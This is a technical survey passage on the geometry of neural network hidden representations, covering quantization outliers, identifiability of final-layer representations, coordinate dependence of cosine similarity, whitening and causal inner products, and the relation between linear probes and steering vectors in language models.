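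Park and colleagues tested these methods on an Adam-trained model and on their own model, with weights and activations quantized to 4 bits. Without rotation, the Adam model's perplexity was 14,476 and theirs was 46. QuaRot reduced these to 16.6 and 14.4, and SpinQuant to 14.9 and 13.7. Rotation doesn't change the function a model computes in exact arithmetic, so nearly all of the Adam model's fragility under quantization came from the orientation of its coordinates.

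The recent methods PrismQuant and GaugeQuant rotate trained models, while *TWEO* (2026) prevents outliers during training by adding a term to the loss, which reduces the largest values from over 10,000 to under 20.

### Directions tied to the prediction

In August 2026, Guda proposed that the stream also has a privileged structure that depends on content. Guda takes the unembedding row for the token the model is about to predict, removes the component of h along this direction, and sorts the remaining directions by how much the stream varies along them across a set of prompts.

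The main evidence comes from ten instruction-tuned models continuing short stories. Guda used a fixed rotation to scramble one group of directions about 70% of the way through the model, at every generated token. Scrambling the group with the greatest variance changed the first token for 64% of prompts and often changed the kind of response, for instance from continuing the story to asking about it. When the next group was scrambled, the text stayed the same for about five tokens on average, then usually continued in the same style with different content. Scrambling twelve random directions had no effect for about 23 tokens.

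This is a real difference in behaviour, but it is weak evidence for the role of the predicted token. Prompts differ more along high-variance directions, so scrambling those directions will probably move h further than scrambling random ones. A better control would scramble the same number of high-variance directions, chosen without reference to the prediction. Guda acknowledges that the random control is imperfect and that the geometric comparisons need other tokens as anchors.

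Guda also finds it striking that the predicted token's direction is 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variance. But two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are typically about 89 degrees apart, so the measured directions are closer together than chance would predict.

Even if the proposal is right, this kind of privilege would differ from that of outlier axes, which are a preference for certain coordinates that a rotation removes. If we rotate the stream, the unembedding rows and the directions of variance rotate with it, so all of Guda's measurements stay the same. The structure is invariant under O(d) and could exist just as well in a network trained with SGD.

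### What an outlier coordinate reveals

In Kaul and colleagues' experiments, the same coordinates had huge values whatever the text, which led them to suspect an artefact of the optimiser. *TWEO* similarly argues that extreme outliers do not depend on the data. A coordinate with huge values may therefore not represent an important feature that particular inputs activate.

A trained model can still depend on artefacts of training. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) removed the most extreme coordinate from the input of the attention layers in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and perplexity rose from 15.7 to 449. Replacing the coordinate's value for each token with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.9. The model depends on the coordinate being large but makes little use of its variation across tokens, so the coordinate works much like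 a constant bias. Most of the increase from removing the coordinate came through the queries and keys, since removing it only from the input to the values gave a perplexity of 16.9.

The bias can lie along any direction, not just a coordinate axis. Rotating the whole model would spread the same constant over all the coordinates, and deleting any one of them would then do far less harm. The deletion experiment is therefore evidence about a direction in the stream, whose alignment with a coordinate axis is evidence about training. The index of that coordinate is arbitrary even under Adam, which treats all the axes alike.

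Large values on particular coordinates can persist without being necessary. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models a separate, protected channel from which to decode their predictions, and the outlier reappeared there on the same coordinate as in the main stream. Yet Park and colleagues' model without outliers averaged 41.4 across ten benchmarks before quantisation, compared with 41.5 for the one trained with Adam. Its heads still put much of their attention on the first token, so this attention pattern does not require extreme activations.

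In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, more than 95% of the coordinates in a typical layer never produced an outlier. High kurtosis driven by the few that did is no reason to think that any of the others represents something by itself.

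## The final readout and cosine similarity

After its last layer, a transformer multiplies the hidden vector h by the unembedding matrix U to get a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For any invertible matrix D, replacing h by Dh and U by UD⁻¹ leaves the scores unchanged. At this layer the converse also holds under mild conditions. If two models always give the same scores, an invertible matrix relates their final hidden vectors, however different their earlier layers are.

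Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the rows of U are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The hidden vectors h₁ = (1, 0) and h₂ = (0, 1) then have scores (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). As in the toy network, applying D = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and adjusting U raises the cosine between the hidden vectors from 0 to 0.71 without changing any score.

### Models with equal scores

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) state the theorem for two models with the same hidden width d and the same list of outputs. The first model has hidden vectors h and readout U, the second has h′ and U′, and U′h′ = Uh for every input. If the vectors h span the whole d-dimensional space and both readouts have rank d, so that neither ignores any direction, then there is exactly one invertible matrix D with h′ = Dh and U′ = UD⁻¹.

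Since U′ has rank d, it has a left inverse, a matrix L with LU′ = I. Multiplying both sides of U′h′ = Uh by L gives h′ = LUh, so h′ = Dh for every input, with D = LU. Substituting this back gives U′Dh = Uh for every h, and because the vectors h span the space, U′D = U. If D were singular, U′D would have rank below d, but U has rank d, so D is invertible. D is also unique, because two matrices that agree on a spanning set are equal.

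We can usually observe only the probabilities, which don't change if we add the same number to all the scores. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, avoid this problem by comparing pairs of tokens. If u_a and u_b are the rows of U for tokens a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (u_a − u_b)h. Equal probabilities therefore mean equal differences between scores, and the same proof works with differences of rows in place of rows. These differences must span d dimensions, which takes at least d + 1 tokens. The smallest GPT-2 has more than enough tokens, about 50,000 for a width of 768. Lee and Kondor show that U has one extra freedom when only the probabilities are known, since adding the same vector to every row changes all the scores for an input by the same amount.

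If the readout has biases, so that the scores are Uh + β, we can cancel them by subtracting the scores for one reference input. The theorem then applies to differences between hidden vectors, provided these span the space, and gives an affine map h′ = Dh + b, where b is a fixed vector. The second model's biases are β − U′b, which cancels the effect of the shift b on the scores. Shifts also change cosines. For example, adding (10, 10) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) raises their cosine from 0 to 0.995.

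*All or None* (2024) extends the analysis to pairs of models with different widths. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layer's vectors were more linearly related across models than those of three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, although the theorem does not strictly apply to models whose outputs differ.

The proof fails for earlier layers because the rest of the network is nonlinear. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) replaces linearity with the assumption that the later layers roughly preserve distances. If they preserved distances exactly, two hidden vectors would be as far apart as their outputs, so two models with the same outputs would have hidden vectors that differ only by a rigid motion. If the later layers can change small distances by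 a factor of up to 1 + L, the error is proportional to √(2L + L²), which is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 1.73 for L = 1. Nelson and colleagues note that the assumption is hard to test. It seems more plausible for an autoencoder, which has to reproduce its input, than for a classifier that gives thousands of different cat pictures nearly the same output.

### Models with similar outputs

Separately trained models almost never have exactly equal outputs, so Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version. If the scores of the two models differ by ε (as a root mean square over inputs), then h′ differs from Dh by at most ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of U′. This follows from h′ − Dh = L(U′h′ − Uh), because the best choice of L stretches vectors by a factor of at most 1/σ. The bound is weak when σ is small, meaning that moving h′ in some direction barely changes the scores. With σ = 0.01,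 for instance, a score error of 0.01 allows a hidden error of 1.

The bound also requires the scores to be close for every token, including those to which both models assign almost no probability. Ordinary training does little to enforce this. It minimises cross-entropy, which is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data's distribution to the model's. KL divergence is the average difference in log-probability, weighted by the first distribution's probabilities. If a token almost never occurs in the data, the divergence hardly changes when the model gives it a probability of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶, even though the corresponding scores differ by about 14.

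Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee similar representations. In their construction, all the unembedding vectors have the same length, and each hidden vector is closest in direction to the correct token's unembedding vector. In the second model, the unembedding vectors are reassigned among the tokens, and each token's hidden vectors are moved to match. Both models give the highest probability to the same tokens, but they rank the other tokens differently because each token has new neighbours. Lengthening the unembedding vectors makes these other tokens less probable. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linear functions of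 each other and 0 when they have no linear relation, stayed at 0.001 or below.

Something similar can happen in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional hidden vectors. In one, the cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between those for automobiles and horses. The two had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close enough for the example to illustrate the theorem, though it does illustrate the mechanism. Two dimensions also leave little room for a cluster to be near all the clusters it resembles. The paper proposes a distance between output distributions that does bound the difference in representations, but the bound was too loose to be informative for these classifiers.

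A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler distance, the root mean square difference between the two models' scores after centring each list of scores at zero. One of its bounds resembles Lee and Kondor's and also divides by a smallest singular value. Another, on the mean canonical correlation, has the advantage of not depending on either model's coordinates.

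KL divergence can bound the score distance too, but only if every token always has a probability of at least some τ. The squared score distance is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. The bound is therefore useless for a language model unless the KL divergence is tiny.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. On a synthetic task, all students matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%. Their mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 when they were trained to minimise KL divergence and 0.999 when they were trained to match the teacher's scores. On a set of bird images, a linear classifier could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's hidden vectors. It did barely better than chance on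 the KL students, but on one type of score-matching student it came within 17 percentage points of its result on the teacher. On both tasks, the score-matching students also reached lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so some of their advantage may come from easier optimisation.

### Cosine similarity in recommender systems

The theorem leaves D free, and cosine similarity depends on D. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed how much this can matter in matrix factorisation, a standard method for recommending films or products. The data matrix X has a row for each user and a column for each item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are user vectors and the rows of B are item vectors. Its prediction for a user and an item is the dot product of their vectors. People then often measure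 how similar two items are by the cosine between their vectors.

Steck and colleagues compared two training objectives. The first adds a penalty λ‖ABᵀ‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Both the predictions and this penalty depend only on the product ABᵀ, so we can multiply any column of A by a nonzero number and divide the same column of B by it without changing either. Together with rotations, these rescalings generate all of GL(k), where k is the length of the vectors.

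For example, suppose there are two items and the best product is ABᵀ = [[0.5, 0.3], [0.3, 0.5]]. Its eigenvectors lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2. We can take the normalised eigenvectors as the columns of B, multiply them by any positive numbers s and t, and choose A to keep ABᵀ the same. The cosine between the two items is then (s² − t²)/(s² + t²). It is 0 if s = t = 1, 0.6 if we split the eigenvalues evenly between A and B, and 0.88 if we put them entirely into B. All three versions make the same predictions for every user.

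Whenever the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, some rescaling makes every item perpendicular to every other. Steck and colleagues call this a "bizarre result", and the choice s = t = 1 is an example of it. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, using 50-dimensional vectors, and found that different rescalings gave very different patterns of similarity between the items.

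The second objective penalises the two sets of vectors separately, with λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²). Only rotations and reflections leave this objective unchanged, much as the weight penalty reduced GL(2) to O(2) in the toy network, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are also the best measure of similarity. The penalty that fixes them is meant to improve predictions and has no term for how alike two films are.

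Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem is the training objective, not cosine similarity. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, rescaling a column generally violates that requirement. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary rescaling has already changed their directions.

This is mostly right, but the proof that the constraint removes all rescalings omits a condition. For example, the item vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have length 1 and span the plane. Multiplying the first coordinate by 4/3 and the second by 3/4 gives (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), which also have length 1. If the user vectors are rescaled inversely, no prediction changes, but the cosine between the items goes from −0.28 to 0.28. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, because its length would become 4/3. In general,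 ruling out all such rescalings requires the vectors of the items' squared coordinates to span the space. To exclude every matrix except rotations and reflections, the products bbᵀ for the item vectors b must span all symmetric matrices, which takes at least k(k + 1)/2 items in k dimensions. For 50-dimensional vectors, that is 1,275 items, more than the 1,000 in the simulation but far fewer than in a large catalogue.

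### Changing the cosines of a trained network

Cain tested the effect in neural networks by multiplying a trained network's last hidden vectors by an invertible matrix D and the classifier's weights by D⁻¹. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, every predicted class stayed the same and no score changed by more than about 0.000015, but the cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.133 on average. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the cosine changed by 0.050 on average.

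Cain also listed the ten nearest neighbours of each hidden vector by cosine, before and after the transformation. The overlap between the lists, defined as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists together, was 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten that share m neighbours have an overlap of m/(20 − m), so 0.72 corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours. This means that about 16% of the neighbours changed, not the 28% that Cain infers for the digits network.

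The effect grows with the condition number of D, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. At a condition number of 1, D is a rotation or reflection, up to scale, and the cosines stay the same. At 20, the cosines in the CIFAR-10 network changed by 0.08 on average, the overlap was 0.63, and the single nearest neighbour changed for 37% of the images.

It follows from algebra that the predictions stay the same and that most choices of D change the cosines. The experiments show only how much the cosines change for the matrices that Cain chose. Whether those matrices are relevant depends on what comes before the readout. If the hidden layer ends in a ReLU, as is common, the only symmetries are generally reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons. Inserting a matrix that mixes neurons then re-describes the trained network, but does not show that training could have produced a network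 with those cosines.

So the experiments do not support the claim that cosine similarity is arbitrary among the networks that training might produce. The conclusion still holds in part, because rescaling individual ReLU neurons also changes cosines. A more convincing experiment would use only such rescalings, perhaps within the range that weight penalties and ordinary initialisation allow.

For many transformers the claim is weaker still, because their last step before the unembedding is RMSNorm, which leaves only O(d) apart from overall scale. The theorem on equal scores extends this from the symmetries of one model to any two models that end this way. Fold the gains into U, so that every normalised vector h has length √d. If two such models always give the same probabilities, then h′ = Dh, and since h′ also has length √d,

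hᵀDᵀDh = hᵀh for every input.

If the products hhᵀ span all symmetric matrices, this implies DᵀD = I, by the same reasoning as for Bouhsine's items, so the two models have the same cosines at the last layer. In this case, the function and the form of the last step together determine the cosines exactly, but models whose outputs are only similar can have different cosines.

### Whitening

Where the cosines are not fixed in this way, one can choose a metric and state the choice. Cain recommends whitening, which takes the metric from the spread of the hidden vectors. If Σ = E[hhᵀ] is the average of hhᵀ over a set of inputs, whitening replaces h by Σ^(−1/2)h. This is equivalent to measuring the original vectors with the metric Σ⁻¹:

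cos(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u · vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

If a change of coordinates turns h into Dh, then Σ becomes DΣDᵀ. The factors of D cancel in uᵀΣ⁻¹v, so these cosines are invariant under all of GL(d). They are not invariant under the shifts that biases allow unless we first subtract the mean from h and use the covariance matrix as Σ.

However, whitening makes the cosines depend on the chosen inputs. A network's hidden vectors for news articles and for computer code have different covariances, so the same two vectors can look similar in one setting and unrelated in the other. Whitening also gives every direction equal weight, including those along which the hidden vectors vary little. In Cain's digits network, the eigenvalues of Σ ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the direction with the least variance about 49 times as much as the direction with the most. If the low-variance directions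 contain mostly noise, that noise counts as much as everything else.

The whitened vectors still have no preferred axes, because rotating them leaves their covariance equal to the identity. Nelson and colleagues remove this freedom with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes along which the coordinates are as statistically independent as possible. ICA leaves only the order and sign of the axes undetermined. They prove that the method still works approximately when two representations are only approximately related by a linear map. In one application, ICA separated biological differences between cells from technical differences between experimental batches in a model of microscope images. Axes found this way reflect the statistics of the inputs and do not depend on how the network stores its coordinates.

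### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch instead take the metric from the unembedding. They call two concepts causally separable if either can vary freely without the other, such as a word's language (English or French) and its gender (male or female). The difference between the unembedding vectors for "king" and "queen" gives a direction for gender, and the difference between those for a word and its translation gives one for language. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

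To find its matrix M, suppose there are d mutually separable concepts whose directions form the columns of an invertible matrix Γ. If M makes these columns perpendicular and of length 1, then ΓᵀMΓ = I, and so M = (ΓΓᵀ)⁻¹. Now write each token's unembedding vector as g = Γa, where the list a says how much of each concept the token has. The key assumption is that these amounts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If we also scale the directions so that each amount has variance 1, the covariance of the unembedding vectors is

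Cov(g) = Γ Cov(a) Γᵀ = ΓΓᵀ,

which gives M = Cov(g)⁻¹. So one can calculate the metric without knowing any of the concepts.

This is whitening again, applied to the unembedding vectors. The covariance gives every token equal weight, however rare, so the result depends on which words and fragments the vocabulary contains. The scaling is also a convention, because other scalings keep the d concepts perpendicular but change the angles between their combinations.

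Park, Choe and Veitch tested the metric on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Directions for unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related concepts, such as pairs of languages, often had larger inner products. The ordinary dot product showed a similar pattern, but less clearly.

### Whether near-orthogonality is evidence

A serious objection is that whitening makes almost any large collection of vectors look nearly perpendicular. If we whiten a large set of d-dimensional vectors with their own covariance, their average squared length is d, and the average squared dot product over all pairs is also d. If the lengths are similar, a typical cosine is about √d/d = 1/√d, whatever the vectors represent. For the 4,096 dimensions of this Llama model, that is about 0.016. When there are only as many vectors as dimensions and we whiten without subtracting the mean,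 every pair is exactly perpendicular, as happened to the items in Steck and colleagues' extreme case.

The near-orthogonality of unrelated concepts is thus weak evidence for the causal inner product. Directions computed from randomly chosen pairs of words should also be nearly perpendicular, so a fair test would include them as a control.

One reply is that whitening fixes only the average. With about 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, some pairs can still have large cosines, and whitening does not determine which. The larger inner products between related concepts are therefore more informative than the small ones between unrelated concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch also used the metric to construct steering vectors, which could change a target concept with little effect on separable ones. This is better evidence, because whitening does not guarantee how an intervention will affect the output.

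### Metrics based on the outputs

The causal inner product compares unembedding vectors, which are reading directions. The corresponding metric for hidden vectors is the inverse matrix, Cov(g). In the three-token example, Cov(g) is one third of [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and the cosine between h₁ and h₂ is 0.5 both before and after we apply D and adjust the unembedding.

This number is the ordinary cosine between the score lists (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). In general, if the unembedding vectors average to zero, u·Cov(g)·v is the dot product of the two score lists divided by the number of tokens. Steck and colleagues use the same logic in one of their suggested remedies, which compares users by their predicted ratings for all items instead of by their learned vectors. For two inputs to one model, Nielsen and colleagues' score distance reduces to distance in this metric, up to a constant factor.

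Comparing score lists gives equal weight to tokens that the model would never produce. One can instead weight tokens by their probability, which leads to the Fisher metric on hidden vectors. If p is the output distribution at h, a small change δ in the hidden vector produces a KL divergence of approximately

½ δᵀ Cov_p(g) δ,

where Cov_p(g) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors when one draws tokens with probabilities p. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* argues for a geometry of this kind, in which distances reflect changes in the output distribution. It too is invariant under GL(d), because δ and g transform in opposite ways.

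The Fisher metric varies from one hidden vector to another, so it doesn't define a single cosine between two distant vectors. It also nearly vanishes when the model is confident. At h = (1, 0) in the three-token example, a unit step along the second coordinate has a squared length of about 0.31. At h = (10, 0), where the first token has a probability above 99.99%, the same step has a squared length of about 0.00005. KL divergence is insensitive to improbable tokens for the same reason, so Nielsen and colleagues could rearrange the hidden vectors with almost no change in the divergence.

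## Probes and steering vectors

Researchers often look for "the direction" in which a language model represents a concept such as formality. One candidate is the weight vector w of a linear probe, whose score wh + b is high for formal texts and low for informal ones. Another is a steering vector v, which makes the model's output more formal and is commonly computed as the mean of h over formal prompts minus the mean over informal ones.

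The cosine between w and v is an unreliable check of whether the two agree. It can depend on the coordinates, because w is a reading direction and v is a writing direction. If every invertible change of coordinates D is allowed and wv is positive, a suitable D can give the cosine any value above 0 and up to 1.

In the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, the cosine between a probe and a steering vector is well defined. It can still be a poor measure of their agreement, because a good probe and a good steering vector for the same concept may point in quite different directions.

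### Weights and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains, using recordings of brain activity, why a linear model can give a large weight to a measurement that contains no signal. In the paper's simplest example, one sensor measures a signal s plus a disturbance n, such as a heartbeat, and a second sensor measures only the disturbance, so h = (s + n, n). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers s, so the best weight vector is w = (1, −1). The second weight is as large in magnitude as the first, although the second sensor measures none of the signal.

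Using w as a steering vector means adding (1, −1) to h, which raises s by 2 but also lowers the disturbance n by 1. Adding (1, 0) instead raises s by 1 and leaves n unchanged. Haufe and colleagues call w a filter and (1, 0) a pattern.

The covariance matrix Σ of the hidden vectors converts one into the other. To derive the rule, write each hidden vector (with the mean subtracted) as a multiple of the probe's output plus a remainder, h = a(wh) + r, and require r to be uncorrelated with wh. Taking the covariance of both sides with wh gives

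a = Σwᵀ / (wΣwᵀ).

If s and n are independent with variances 1 and 4, then Σ = [[5, 4], [4, 4]], Σwᵀ = (1, 0) and wΣwᵀ = 1, so a = (1, 0), as expected.

A change of coordinates D turns Σ into DΣDᵀ and wᵀ into D⁻ᵀwᵀ, so the pattern a becomes Da, as a writing direction should. This holds for every D in GL(d). The pattern is also the smallest change that raises the probe's output by 1, when size is measured after whitening. The change (0, −1) also raises the output by 1, but its whitened length is 1.12, compared with 1 for the pattern.

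*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that regressing the hidden vectors on a binary label gives the difference between the class means, which is the usual steering vector. For a least-squares probe with two classes, the pattern is exactly parallel to this difference.

In language models, a probe's weights and its pattern point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 probes on two models and found a median cosine of 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern and the difference of means had a median cosine of 0.99 in both models, but this agreement mostly follows from the algebra.

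*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that a probe's pattern depends on its weights only through the predictions they make. Two probes that give every text in the data the same score therefore have the same pattern, however different their weights are.

A pattern still describes correlations in a dataset. If the formal texts are longer than the informal ones, the difference of means also includes whatever represents length. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) therefore assumes that the unwanted concept varies independently of the wanted one in the data used to estimate the direction.

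We can compare a probe w with a steering vector v without choosing a metric by dividing the change that v makes in the probe's score by the score's standard deviation, which gives wv/√(wΣwᵀ). In the sensor example, adding (1, 0) moves the score by one standard deviation. This ratio is the same in every coordinate system, but it depends on the data.

### Why accurate probes can steer badly

Reading and writing come apart most sharply in directions along which the hidden vectors hardly vary. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse probes fitted by ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ|w|² to the squared error. Along each principal component of the n training vectors, the weight is

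(covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n).

Suppose one component has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, while another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the second component has the larger weight by far. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights are about 0.50 and 0.10.

Emneby and colleagues tested the consequences in Llama-2-7B with probes for the birth years of 8,000 people. They replaced the component of one person's hidden vector along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. The unpenalised probe decoded birth year most accurately, but intervening along its direction gave a mean squared error of 13.7, the same as no intervention. The error was 7.1 for the best ridge probe and 6.4 for a direction trained directly on the outcome of the intervention.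 In a small transformer for which they could enumerate every input, the plane spanned by the unpenalised probe's weights was almost perpendicular (89.8 degrees) to the plane trained on interventions, so sampling noise cannot be the whole explanation.

As λ grows, the ridge weights turn towards the covariance of h with the target, which is the unpenalised probe's pattern. The penalty may therefore help partly by turning a reading direction into something closer to a writing direction. But the interventions worked best at an intermediate λ, so the pattern is not necessarily the direction the network uses. The intervention also reads and writes along the same vector. Reading with the weights w and writing along the pattern a would test an unpenalised probe more fairly.

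### Probes that work in any coordinates

If a change of coordinates takes a hidden representation h to Dh, the linear probe w has an exact counterpart, wD⁻¹, in the new coordinates. A probe restricted to a few coordinates usually has no counterpart with the same restriction. Lee and Kondor ask which families of probes always contain the counterparts of their members. They allow every affine change of coordinates, h to Dh + b, which is the freedom at the final readout. They require the family to be a finite-dimensional vector space of continuous functions, so that a probe cannot be flexible enough to learn any task by itself. Apart from the family containing only the zero function, the only such families are the polynomials up to some fixed degree.

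The one-variable case shows why. If a family is closed under shifts and rescaling and contains ReLU(x), it must also contain ReLU(x − t) for every t. Each of these bends in a different place, so none is a combination of finitely many others, and the family has infinite dimension. Shifting eˣ only multiplies it by a constant, but rescaling x produces e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, which are again independent. Shifting and rescaling x² gives (sx + t)², which is always a combination of x², x and 1. Subtracting shifted copies of x² produces x and 1, so a family that contains x² must include the lower powers too.

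The theorem requires the family to be a vector space. A neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons keeps that form under any affine change of coordinates and has a fixed number of parameters. The theorem excludes such networks only because the sum of two can need twenty neurons. The result also depends on which coordinate changes are allowed. If only rotations and reflections are allowed, any function of the length |h|, such as exp(−|h|²), spans a stable family of dimension one.

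Degree-2 probes help when a label depends on how two features combine. In a synthetic test, two features each took the value 1 or −1, and the label said whether they were equal. A linear probe scored 50%, which is chance, and a quadratic probe scored 100%. Lee and Kondor then tested whether probes could detect subject-verb agreement in number in Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. They fed scores from 30 linear probes at each of the two words into a second probe. They report AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where chance is 0.5. A linear second probe scored 0.73 to 0.76, a full quadratic scored 0.82 to 0.87, and a restricted quadratic that multiplies two linear functions and adds a linear term scored 0.90 to 0.96.

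The restricted version probably performs better because it has 184 coefficients to fit, against 1,891 for the full quadratic. The restriction also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, since a product of two linear functions is still a product of two linear functions after a linear change of coordinates. A limit on the number of monomials does depend on that choice, because a 45-degree rotation turns the single monomial x₁x₂ into (y₁² − y₂²)/2, which has two. The restricted probes do not form a vector space, so Lee and Kondor's best family lies outside their classification. Agreement needs degree 2 by construction, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often other concepts need it.

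### Moving probes between models

Lee and Kondor call the directions that don't affect any score in a set of probes the probe-invisible subspace. If the only probe is the toy network's readout (2, 3), this subspace consists of the multiples of (3, −2), and adding any of them to h leaves the score unchanged. If we treat hidden vectors that differ only by a vector in this subspace as the same, we get the probe-visible quotient, which in the toy network is the single number 2h₁ + 3h₂.

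Lee and Kondor prove that if two models have sets of probes that compute the same functions of the input, their probe-visible quotients are linearly equivalent, and the probes determine the map between them. This is because each point in either quotient corresponds to a list of probe scores, and both models produce the same list for a given input. The models can have different hidden widths and can differ arbitrarily in directions invisible to the probes.

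To use this in practice, they trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and fitted a linear map between its quotient and another model's hidden vectors, using unlabelled texts run through both. They then applied the probes to the second model without any labels from it. For Mistral-7B, the AUROC was:

| Concept | Qwen-7B (source) | Mistral-7B | Randomly initialised control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
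| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

Sentiment transfers almost perfectly, but the jailbreaking probe loses most of its value.

Lee and Kondor also argue that mapping only the quotient is safer than mapping the whole hidden vector, because it reveals which concepts the probes do not cover. For privacy violations, which they left out of the set of probes, transfer to Mistral reached an AUROC of 0.677 through the quotient and 0.929 through the whole vector. They count such cases as "silent failures" of the whole-vector method because the probes provide no evidence that the result is reliable, but a monitor with an AUROC of 0.929 has not failed. The quotient seems more useful for identifying transfers that need checking than for carrying them out.

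The warning itself relies on a metric because it uses the fraction of a new probe's weight vector that lies in the span of the existing probes, which was 0.014 for privacy violations. A GL(d) transformation can change this fraction, although it preserves whether a vector lies in the span. Two probes with nearly perpendicular weights can also have strongly correlated scores, which helps explain why a concept with so little overlap still transferred better than chance.

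### The null space of a steering vector

Some steering vectors have no effect on a model's output, just as there are directions that no probe detects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a unique steering vector therefore cannot be recovered from a model's behaviour.

Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to h. Adding a small vector v to h changes the scores by about Jv. If v₀ is in the null space of J, meaning Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. In the toy network, J is the readout (2, 3), and adding either (1, −1) or (−2, 1) changes the output by −1. These two steering vectors have the same effect because they differ by the null vector (−3, 2), even though the cosine between them is −0.95.

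The argument is sound whenever J has a null space. In a language model, J has far more rows than columns, so it need not have one. For the argument to apply to a steering vector that works across many prompts, the prompts would also need to share null directions. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) gives some support, concluding from the singular values of a modified Jacobian that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. However, a long enough vector along a direction with a small but nonzero singular value will still change the output.

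Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each steering vector v as a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts and applied it at the middle layer. They then added a random unit vector perpendicular to v and used classifiers to score the resulting text for the trait. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two mean scores divided by their standard deviation, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d ranged from 0.06 to 0.19. With 50 per trait, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 and exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

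Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with the first principal component of the hidden vectors from the same prompts. In what they call their most striking case, sentiment in Llama, the cosine between the two was −0.54, but steering with them produced texts that differed by a d of only 0.19.

### Whether the test could have failed

The perpendicular vector has length 1, but v is a raw difference of means and can be much longer. If v has length 10, adding the unit vector turns it by less than 6 degrees. Such a small change would produce similar texts under almost any theory, including one in which J has no null space.

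A separate test in the paper added random perpendicular vectors as long as v and measured the change in the output scores directly. Adding one changed the scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering with v did, whereas a vector in the null space would not have changed them at all. Some of this change could be a uniform shift of all the scores, which softmax ignores, but the result counts against the claim that most random directions have no effect.

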